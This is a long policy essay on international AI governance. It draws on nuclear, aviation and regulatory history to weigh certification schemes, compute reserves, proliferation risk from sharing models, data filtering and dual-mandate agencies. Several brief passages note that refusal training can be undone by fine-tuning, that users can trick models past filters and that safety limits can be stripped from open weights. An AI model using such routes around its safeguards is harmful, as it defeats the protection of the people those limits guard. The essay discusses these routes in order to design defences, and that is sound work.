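An AI fund could copy the idea of incremental costs more safely than the whole scheme. It might pay the extra cost of making a data centre secure, or the cost of testing a model before a ministry uses it. Recipients would get something useful, and most of the money would go directly into safety. But they might not value this help as much as free computing power, and the fund would have little influence over them if they did not value what it offered.

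### Certification and access to markets

Robert Trager and colleagues apply the other half of the ozone bargain to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organisation that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies. A country would qualify if its laws met the standards and its regulators enforced them. The organisation would not have to license every model, and governments would keep direct control of their own companies.

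Certified countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and by refusing to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A software company in an uncertified country could lose foreign customers and access to hardware even if its own product were safe, so it would have good reason to lobby its government for better regulation.

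Trager and colleagues draw on existing schemes for regulating aviation and shipping and for combating money laundering. The aviation scheme shows how such pressure works. In May 2021 American regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, while American airlines were free to expand. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

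The scheme against money laundering has also had large effects. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national output. Banks treat listed countries as risky even though the Task Force does not order them to stop lending. Both examples show that governments will change their laws to keep access to a market, but not that they will give up something they regard as vital to their security.

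AI would be harder to certify at the border. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but they cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. In 1993, members of the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not practical to ban products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. An AI import ban would probably have to start with things that are easier to trace, such as cloud services, commercial models and chips.

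According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, the same level as MAGIC's ceiling. A threshold that low would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but certifiers would also have to examine many more national regulators and developers.

The scheme could put pressure even on countries that do not need aid, since an AI exporter that lost access to the European market could not replace it by downloading a model. But the threat works only if enough large markets take part. An exporter could ignore the first members if they bought only 5% of the world's AI services, but few could do so if the members bought 50%. The United States and China each have a huge home market and can retaliate against countries that shut out their companies, so the early members would need to have a large combined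 market and be willing to risk retaliation.

### Why buyers doubt suppliers

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and India promised to use only American fuel in them. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law banning nuclear exports to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, unless they accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities.

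India refused, saying that a new American law could not change an existing contract. President Jimmy Carter pushed through another shipment in 1980 after winning a Senate vote by 48 to 46, but in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier.

Congress had reason to cut off the fuel, since India had used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. But the cut-off did not restrain India. India kept Tarapur under safeguards, but it continued to refuse wider inspections and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It also worked on its own replacement fuel. When it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it insisted on American support for a fuel reserve to protect it against another interruption.

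Other buyers could see that a supplier's legislature might add conditions halfway through a contract, even if the buyer had broken no rule. A buyer that expects this will value the benefit less from the start, as the country with an unreliable supplier does in the model. It may also build its own enrichment plant, which could later make material for bombs.

The IAEA tried to reduce this fear by setting up a fuel bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million on condition that governments gave another $100 million. The agency's Board approved the plan in 2010, the storage site in Kazakhstan opened in 2017, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor.

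A member can buy from the bank if it loses its normal supply for exceptional reasons and cannot find a replacement on the market or through another government. The member must have a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency must have found no diversion of material. The buyer pays the market price in advance. The agency owns the uranium, so the original supplier cannot veto a sale. The Director General can approve a sale under rules the Board has already adopted. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency signed transit agreements with Russia and China.

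The bank came more than three decades after the Tarapur dispute, and its one reactor load of uranium would not support a large nuclear industry for long. A buyer would still need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods. Some developing countries also worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants, so its rules had to state that users gave up no rights. Still, the bank separates the question of whether a state has broken its safety commitments from the question of whether the supplier's politicians are angry with it, which the Tarapur dispute had mixed together.

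### What an AI reserve would need

Buyers of AI have similar reasons for doubt. The American chip rule of 2025 was soon withdrawn, and a company can raise its prices, retire a model or leave a country without consulting the government that depends on it.

An AI agency could not solve this by stockpiling chips. Uranium keeps for decades, but chips become outdated within a few years and waste money while idle. As a rough illustration, 10,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, twice the original budget of the fuel bank. The agency would also have to pay for buildings and electricity, and replace the chips after perhaps five years.

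The agency would do better to reserve part of the capacity of working data centres. Suppliers could promise that if one of them cut off a member in good standing, the others would take over that member's most important services. The agency would need contracts in several countries, so that no single government could close all the data centres. American export rules complicate this, since they can cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Without a binding waiver from the American government, a data centre in Kazakhstan or Switzerland might have to refuse the same customers as one in Virginia.

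Computing capacity would not be enough if the member's services relied on a closed model that the supplier had withdrawn. The agency could keep a copy of the weights with a trusted custodian, which would run the model for the member without handing it over. Developers would see this as a security risk, and a stolen copy would do far more damage than a stolen shipment of reactor fuel. A cheaper solution would be to help each member keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. It would be a few months behind the closed model, but the clinics would stay open. However, the backup would also leave the member better off outside the agency, and so less afraid of expulsion.

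The rules for withdrawing benefits from a member would have to be at least as precise as the rules for granting them. Suppose an agency finds that a member has hidden a large training run. It could suspend new computing time at once, continue basic public services for six months, and restore everything if inspectors confirmed that the work had stopped. A quarrel over tariffs or a vote at the United Nations would not affect the member's benefits. Because one president's promise does not bind the next, suppliers would have to write these rules into their own laws or contracts.

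### Poor states and leading states

Conditional access affects countries very differently. A poor state with no data centres may value it highly, because $20 million worth of computing could be more than its whole national supply. It would give up almost nothing by agreeing to restraint, since it could not train a frontier model anyway. It would probably join and comply, but this would make the world little safer unless a reckless foreign developer had hoped to move there.

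The greatest leverage may be over countries with plenty of money and electricity but no advanced chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They want large numbers of chips, have few suppliers, and could host a dangerous training run. Canada's pressure on Italy worked in these circumstances. The leverage would shrink if another supplier offered similar chips with fewer conditions.

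The United States and China have little to gain from an agency's benefits. They already have the models and most of the computing power, and they could lose their lead by accepting restraint. Suppose membership gave one of them services worth $1 billion a year, but it expected a cap on frontier training to cost $100 billion. No plausible fund could make up the difference. Nuclear history supports this. Verdier found that wealthier and more populous countries were slower to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, presumably because they could more easily build their own bomb. The treaty also let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs.

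A leading state might accept limits for other reasons. It may fear losing control of its own systems, want to keep foreign customers, or be willing to slow down if its rival does the same. An agency could help rivals slow down together by checking that both do so, but offering them a share of someone else's computing power would not give either a reason to agree.

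## Does sharing the technology spread the danger?

A benefit that persuades a government to promise restraint may also help it break the promise. In 1998 Iraq, under a United Nations embargo that allowed medical imports, bought several lithotripters, which break up kidney stones without surgery. It also ordered 120 extra electronic switches as spare parts. A lithotripter needs such a switch to work, but the same switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Germany approved the machines, but the spare parts never arrived.

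The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. An agency required to spread such technology could cause the proliferation it exists to prevent. Political scientists have tested this objection against decades of nuclear aid and disagree about whether it holds.

### What nuclear aid did

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which uses data on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found this even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concludes that no aid is "proliferation-proof".

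Civil nuclear aid can lead to a weapons programme even if the recipient did not plan one. The aid trains people and creates a nuclear bureaucracy whose officials want bigger projects. If the government later feels threatened, a bomb would be cheaper and quicker to build than it once was.

Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, the forerunner of the article, estimates that each additional agreement raised the rate at which countries started weapons programmes by about 11%, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and form of government. A long-standing rival raised the rate by 868%, and an industrial base by 325%. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when, by one scholarly dating, it began its weapons programme. Fuhrmann puts the increase from those eight extra agreements at 88%, which is eight times 11%. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so the increase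 would be nearer 130%.

These estimates are less solid than they look. Fuhrmann uses two lists of programme dates, and with one of them the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, once he includes all the main controls. His count also gives a vague agreement the same weight as one that led to a power station. By 2000 Japan had received 122 agreements and Italy 112, yet neither appears on either list of countries with weapons programmes.

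Causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help first. Fuhrmann found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. His main test partly addresses this by dropping each country once its weapons programme begins, but it cannot account for leaders who want a bomb and have not yet started a programme.

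The closest parallel to aid from a dual-mandate AI agency is the aid that the IAEA itself provides. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied that aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They linked proliferation to technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle, as Miller reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The fuel cycle runs from mining and enriching uranium to handling spent fuel. It makes sense that this kind of aid would matter most, because a country that learns to process reactor fuel learns part of what it needs to make a bomb, and it learns very little of that from a new hospital radiation machine.

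An agency could therefore reduce the risk by refusing aid in the most sensitive fields, but refusals cause resentment. When the IAEA's Board acted on worries about projects in Iran, which was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak, several developing countries protested. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela were among those complaining that the aid programme had become a political tool. Syria was secretly building a reactor of its own at the time. In response to the complaints, Western diplomats said the Board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

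### Why power stations rarely led to bombs

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied nuclear energy programmes rather than agreements. He counts a country as having a programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
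| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann. Over 20 years, those rates would give a country with an energy programme about a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 4% for a country without one. But the higher rate rests on only about four cases. When Miller counts only countries with a working reactor, their rate is 0.17%, lower than the 0.25% for countries without one.

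Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After adjusting for this, Miller finds that an energy programme raises the odds of pursuing a bomb by about 40%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance in his data. Seven of the nine versions of the test he ran instead pointed to a lower likelihood of pursuing weapons, and none of the nine results was statistically significant. He acknowledges that energy and weapons programmes are both rare, so his tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

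The timing is more persuasive. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the countries that did pursue them, only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. One reason is that power stations attract attention. Foreign companies visit, inspectors install cameras, and intelligence agencies know which buildings and scientists to watch. The assessments in the table fit this explanation, although Miller could use only those the US government had declassified.

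The other reason is that a country receiving nuclear technology can come to depend on its supplier. Taiwan was pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s while building power stations that ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most officials said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity. Sweden had planned its civil programme partly as a source of plutonium for bombs, but it came to rely on American heavy water and then on American enriched uranium, which gave the United States a way to discourage the military project.

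Dependence did not always stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all did so while they had energy programmes. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important. Miller concludes that restraint depends heavily on severe sanctions.

Civil programmes have also spread the ability to make bombs more widely than the bombs themselves. Twenty-one countries that have not acquired nuclear weapons have built plants that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and 15 of them had energy programmes. These governments would still need time to build a weapon, and others may notice. Somebody with a powerful AI model, however, could switch it from a peaceful task to a harmful one in minutes.

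Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to make weapons. This would be hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's results, but Miller's findings are compatible with them. Miller suggests that minor aid attracts little attention and is easy to do without, whereas a power programme is conspicuous and depends on foreign supplies. If he is right, many small AI grants that nobody follows up could be riskier than one large service that a country uses every day and the supplier can observe.

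### Seven ways to share AI

Some forms of AI sharing resemble a power station that depends on foreign fuel, and others resemble a physics degree.

| Form | What the recipient gains | Misuse it allows | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service, such as an app for nurses | Help with a particular task, without needing AI specialists | Little beyond that task, unless users trick the model inside it | Yes, at once |
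| Structured access | A strong general model on which local firms can build | Harmful requests that get past the filters; using the answers to train another model | Yes, at once, but users keep the answers they have saved |
| Hosted compute | The ability to train and adapt models | Undeclared training; removing the safety limits from an open-weight model | Yes, but not the models that users have already copied out |
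| Licensed weights | Local control, privacy and a service that survives a broken connection | Theft; retraining without the safety limits | By contract, but hardly in practice |
| Open weights | The same, without anyone's permission | Anything the model can do, by anyone in the world | No |
| Chips | Several years of independent computing | Any training or use that the chips can handle; resale | Only future deliveries, unless remote controls on the chips work |
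| Training of engineers | The ability to choose, test, adapt and eventually build AI | Use of the same skills in a military or reckless project | No |

The first two are the closest to Miller's power stations, because the supplier can watch how people use the service and the recipient would miss it if the supplier withdrew it. But a supplier that can read a ministry's requests to look for misuse can also read them for other reasons, and many governments would rather not let a foreign company or agency see their work.

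Hosted compute lies in between. The operator of a shared data centre, such as one of the pools in Gomes's 2026 scheme, can see who is using the chips, for how long and roughly what kind of work they are doing. The operator would notice a long training run, but not the short job of removing a downloaded model's safety training.

Licensing a model's weights and releasing them openly differ in who could misuse them. A licence limits lawful use to one ministry or company, which the agency can vet and sue, but the agency still has to assume that someone will eventually try to steal the weights. Anyone can get open weights, so the agency has to consider the most dangerous person who might use them, not just the intended recipient.

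Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq kept the expertise it had gained from foreign help. People also keep their AI skills after the project where they learned them ends. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company founded in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But in 2015 a team at the laboratory also invented deep residual networks, a design that improved AI research everywhere, so both sides benefited from the sharing.

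Refusing to train engineers would usually be a mistake, because a country without them cannot test the systems it imports. Thousands of universities and free online courses already teach the basic skills. An agency could reasonably train people to evaluate, secure and adapt models, but leave out the specialised knowledge needed to train a frontier model.

The agency would also have to assess its grants together. A country might receive an open-weight model from one programme, computing time from another and a course in retraining models from a third. Each grant could pass a safety review, but together they would provide everything needed to remove the model's safety limits. The Iraqi order was suspicious for a similar reason. Lithotripters and spare switches were normal purchases for a hospital, but 120 switches were far too many for a few machines.

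### Taking out the dangerous parts

Developers could avoid part of the problem by sharing models that lack the most dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

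By this measure, the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It looks more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. The shared model was still a much better hacker than its predecessor. Breaking into software requires many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a developer could probably remove more of the hacking ability only by making the model a worse programmer, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it.

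The removal also hinders defenders, who attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Because Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone with enough computing power can try to teach the model what the company left out.

Biological knowledge may be easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for small language models. The resulting models scored poorly on tests of that subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This protection is much stronger than training a model to refuse requests, which researchers have undone by further training on ten examples.

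However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question. The models also had 6.9 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A much larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently kept most of its hacking ability because it had learned ordinary programming.

An agency cannot filter a model that somebody else has already trained. It would have to persuade developers to make a filtered version in advance, perhaps by promising to buy access for dozens of countries.

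### When safety work helps a rival

Sharing safety research rather than models can still be risky, because some of that research also makes models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models better behaved and more useful, so a country that learned the technique from a rival would get both improvements.

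Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in safety cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China:

- it may advance the abilities of AI everywhere, including harmful ones;
- it may help one rival catch up with the other;
- it may reveal secrets about other technologies;
- it may give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a way into software that both sides use.

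They then consider four kinds of joint work, and think verification research and writing shared safety procedures are the easiest for rivals to do together. Proving how much computing a training run used, for example, does not make the model any better, and shared procedures mostly put into writing what both sides already know. Shared computing and software are harder, because people can use them for almost any kind of AI research. Joint testing of models is also harder, because it may involve national secrets. A test of whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has to draw on knowledge that governments do not want to publish.

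These are researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and the four are not sharply separated. For example, a team that develops chips for verification may need to explain how its best existing chips work. A partner might also build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

The same paper gives a nuclear example of safety technology worth sharing with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, and neither country wanted the other to have an accident. An AI agency could look for equivalents that would mainly help a rival keep its own systems under control,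 such as methods for protecting model weights from theft or a common form for reporting incidents.

### The cost of holding back

A supplier that refuses to share nuclear technology may know less about what a country is doing. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired the means to enrich uranium in secret, and by 1991 it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Miller warns that stopping a country from building power stations is "no panacea", because a secret programme may be as likely to succeed and gives outsiders less influence.

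This supports Gomes's argument that restrictions on AI push people towards systems that nobody supervises. The parallel is weaker for the largest training runs, because a country without advanced chips has no secret alternative that works nearly as well.

People also need access to strong models to defend themselves. An attacker with such a model may need to find only one weakness in one hospital's computers, while every hospital has to fix its own weaknesses. If only rich countries can use the model, attackers can target countries with poorer defences. This is a good reason to give defenders a new model before the public gets it. It is a weaker reason to publish the weights on the first day, because attackers can often act as soon as they have the model, while a hospital may take weeks to install an update.

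Defence is also harder in biology than in software. A company can distribute a software fix over the internet in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and cold storage. Wide access to an AI model would speed up only some of those steps. So the case for sharing models with defenders is stronger for finding software flaws than for the most sensitive work on viruses.

Supporters of sharing can also point out that strong models are already public. A grant of access increases danger only to the extent that it adds to what people could do anyway. If anyone can download a model that does the same dangerous task equally well, giving a ministry controlled access to another one adds almost no danger. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, which suggests that this will often be true.

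But the comparison has to concern the dangerous task itself, because two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in biology or hacking, especially if only one developer filtered its training data. Developers could also use the comparison to justify a long series of releases. If each new open model were only 5% better at something dangerous than the best one already public, then after 15 releases the public would have a model about twice as good at it as at the start, although no single release had added much.

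The reply also complicates conditional access, because the benefits most likely to encourage restraint are the ones outsiders cannot easily match, and those need the most careful safety review.

### A health ministry that needs a biology model

Suppose the health ministry of an imaginary tropical country with 20 million people asks an AI agency for help giving nurses advice in two local languages. The country's national laboratory also wants help analysing the genes of dengue and influenza viruses from patients, to find out whether tests and drugs still work. Its scientists would later like to help develop vaccines.

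An ordinary open-weight model, adapted to the two languages and checked by local doctors, would be enough for the nurses and add very little danger.

Laboratory work is a harder case, because a model that predicts well how a virus will change could also help someone make it more dangerous. The safest public tools may therefore be the least useful for this work. When the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released the open biology model Evo 2 in 2025, it had excluded all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant leaving out viruses such as dengue and influenza.

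The agency could give the ministry the weights of a stronger model. Patient data would then stay in the country, and the laboratory could keep working if a storm cut the internet connection. But one dishonest employee could copy the weights for people the agency had never vetted.

Structured access would suit the laboratory better. The agency might give accounts to 12 named scientists, log their requests and have a person review the most sensitive ones. The laboratory would remove patients' names before uploading anything. If the law barred genetic data from leaving the country, a custodian could run the model in a locked data centre there without letting the ministry copy the weights.

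Somebody would have to pay for the reviews. If the scientists sent 2,000 requests a month and the filter stopped 3% of them, a reviewer would have to look at 60, nearly all legitimate. At 20 minutes each, that is 20 hours of expert work a month. During an epidemic, the number of reviews might triple when the laboratory most needed quick answers. The agency would need reviewers on call and a rule that let the laboratory continue routine analysis during a review.

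Suppose an army laboratory borrows one of the accounts. The reviewer notices questions that have nothing to do with diagnosing patients, and the agency suspends all 12 accounts while it investigates. The nurses' service continues because it runs on a separate model. The army keeps any answers it has already saved, so the speed of the review matters more than the length of the suspension.

Before setting up any of this, the agency should check whether the restricted model is worth restricting. It could test both the restricted model and the best public one on the laboratory's real tasks and a confidential set of dangerous ones. If the public model completed 78 of 100 laboratory tasks and the restricted one 80, the ministry might as well use the public model and spend the money on laboratory equipment. If the scores were 40 and 80, the controlled service would be worth its cost. The agency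 would have to repeat the comparison every few months, because a new public model could match the restricted one.

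## Can one organisation both promote and police a technology?

An agency that reviewed the virus laboratory's requests would be checking a service it had a duty to provide. If the review went badly, the agency would lose a successful project, and the staff who ran it might lose their jobs. Any organisation that both promotes and polices a technology faces this conflict, because its budget, its reputation and its staff's careers can come to depend on the growth of the technology it is supposed to restrain. The conflict can do harm in at least three ways.

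A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A regulator that also promotes the industry is especially exposed to capture, because it needs the industry to succeed and works with the industry's engineers every day. Many people also blame capture on the fees that industries pay to their regulators, but *Structuring Regulators*, a 2015 review of research by Christopher Carrigan and Lindsey Poole of George Washington University, found little systematic evidence for this. It gives the example of an American offshore oil regulator that kept some of the fees it collected. Those fees came from leases that were not yet producing, so the regulator would have earned more by refusing permission to produce oil.

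An agency that both promotes and polices AI may neglect the policing, because staff with two jobs tend to put their effort where managers can see results. The agency could count the engineers it trained and the hours of computing it delivered, but not the accidents its inspectors prevented. A regulator can also neglect one of its duties when neither is promotion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and Israel each had to protect bank customers and keep the banks sound. When politicians and the press demanded more consumer protection, the British regulator focused on that and neglected risky lending, while the Israeli one resisted the pressure.

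Member governments may want different tasks funded. Those that want inspections may have to pay for aid to get them, and those that want aid may have to pay for inspections. The IAEA is a better test of this problem than national regulators, which each answer to one government.

### Four national regulators

The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the strongest evidence against giving one organisation both jobs. A 1954 law required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. One commissioner worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry. The next year, a group of utilities applied for a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more fuel than it uses. The AEC granted the permit despite the reservations of its own panel of outside experts,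 according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

By then, companies were designing plants so large that the containment building might not hold if the core melted. Safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested. The AEC planned a test reactor but diverted money from it and other safety research to breeder development. In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The experiments were poor imitations of a real power plant, but the AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The AEC's chairman was seeking the president's support for the breeder at the time.

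In this case the promotional duty clearly led the AEC to take money from safety and delay bad news, but the agency also had too few regulatory staff. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as much work, and even a regulator with no other duties would have struggled with that increase.

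According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by then that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Separating the roles did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some people also think that a regulator with no stake in an industry's growth becomes too strict. An opinion article in Public Utilities Fortnightly complains that the NRC keeps "a tight tourniquet around new reactor designs". The same article finds no evidence that the AEC was less than scrupulous as a regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the hidden test results.

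The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a weaker case. Its founding law of 1958 required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* recounts that Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's duties that October.

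Congress acted before the crash investigators reported in 1997. The investigators blamed a contractor for packing oxygen generators unsafely, the airline for failing to supervise the contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The FAA had earlier rejected such a rule as too expensive for the benefit. Concern for the airlines may have influenced that decision, but regulators with no duty to promote an industry also weigh costs, and nobody showed that the FAA's dual duty to promote and regulate aviation caused the crash.

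The change in the law was also smaller than it sounds. The amended law still listed "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among the FAA's aims, although Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, a summary for voters, describes the agency as responsible only for safety from then on. The FAA also kept relying on the industry's expertise. It left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend even more on the companies it oversaw, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

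The Minerals Management Service, the US offshore oil regulator, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected revenue from them and oversaw their safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the government began to divide the agency into three. An independent commission found that combining leasing with safety had created dangerous conflicts of interest, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by the environmental group NRDC.

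Carrigan later concluded that this explanation was only partly right. The revenue collectors and safety inspectors already worked in separate divisions, so collecting revenue was unlikely to distort inspections. The leasing and safety staff did work closely together, but a review of Carrigan's work by the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that the pressure to favour drilling came mainly from politicians and the public. The agency's structure made that pressure easier to apply.

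In July 2026 the government partly reversed the split. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, puts leasing and safety back in one bureau but keeps revenue collection separate. The department argues that the companies' operational failures caused the disaster and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could harm safety oversight. If Carrigan is right, combining leasing and safety is riskier than combining the two tasks the department kept apart, which did little harm to each other.

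Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, the government decided to move regulation to the Environment Ministry, and a new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012. Before it opened, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and accused the government, the regulators and the plant's owner of collusion. The commission found that the regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but had not made the owner act.

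This is strong evidence of capture, but weaker evidence that the regulator's place in the ministry caused it. Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the prime minister's Cabinet Office with no duty to promote nuclear power. Yet in its 1990 guidelines, the commission told reactor designers that they need not plan for a long loss of power like the one that later happened at Fukushima.

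### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters are poor evidence on their own, because few people investigate the structure of an agency when nothing has gone wrong. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) is the main attempt to compare regulators systematically. Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 for how well it achieved its goals. He combined these into an average for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight. Carrigan's dissertation (2012), from which the book grew, produced these results:

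| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other major duties | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed duties scored 24% lower than the pure regulators and 15% lower than those that did not regulate. (A Cato Institute review gives 32% and 17% because it measures how much higher the other two groups scored.) After Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leanings, mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest.

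Both kinds of work suffered in the mixed agencies, where regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. Other duties therefore did not simply drain effort from regulation, which would have left the regulatory programmes with the lower score. Confusion about the agency's goals explains part of the poor performance. In mixed agencies, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to those goals, compared with 32% in the other two groups. But mixed agencies still performed worse after Carrigan allowed for this difference.

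Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests another reason: agencies struggle when they have to take conflicting stances towards the people they deal with. An AI agency would often have to do this. It might spend a year helping a ministry build a data centre and then have to treat the same officials as suspects.

Carrigan's study is a limited guide to AI. Only 11 of the agencies did nothing but regulate. The budget office, which worked for a Republican president, gave higher scores to agencies with conservative reputations, although Carrigan adjusted for this. Most of the extra duties in the mixed group, which includes the tax service and the public land agency, were not promotional. Legislators may also combine duties where the work is unusually difficult, in which case the agencies might have scored badly under any structure.

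Carrigan nevertheless thinks it can be better to keep competing duties together, because one duty may depend on work done for another. The Minerals Management Service was itself created to fix poor coordination between older agencies. Before the oil spill, reformers blamed poor revenue collection on the separation of its revenue and safety staff, and wanted the two to work more closely. The 2026 order fits a costly cycle that Carrigan describes, in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after a scandal and later merge them again.

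An AI agency that offered a computing service would have to decide whether to share the service's usage records with its inspectors. Customers might see the service as a form of surveillance if the agency shared the records freely, but withholding them would remove one of the best reasons for having one organisation both promote and police AI.

### How the IAEA pays for its two tasks

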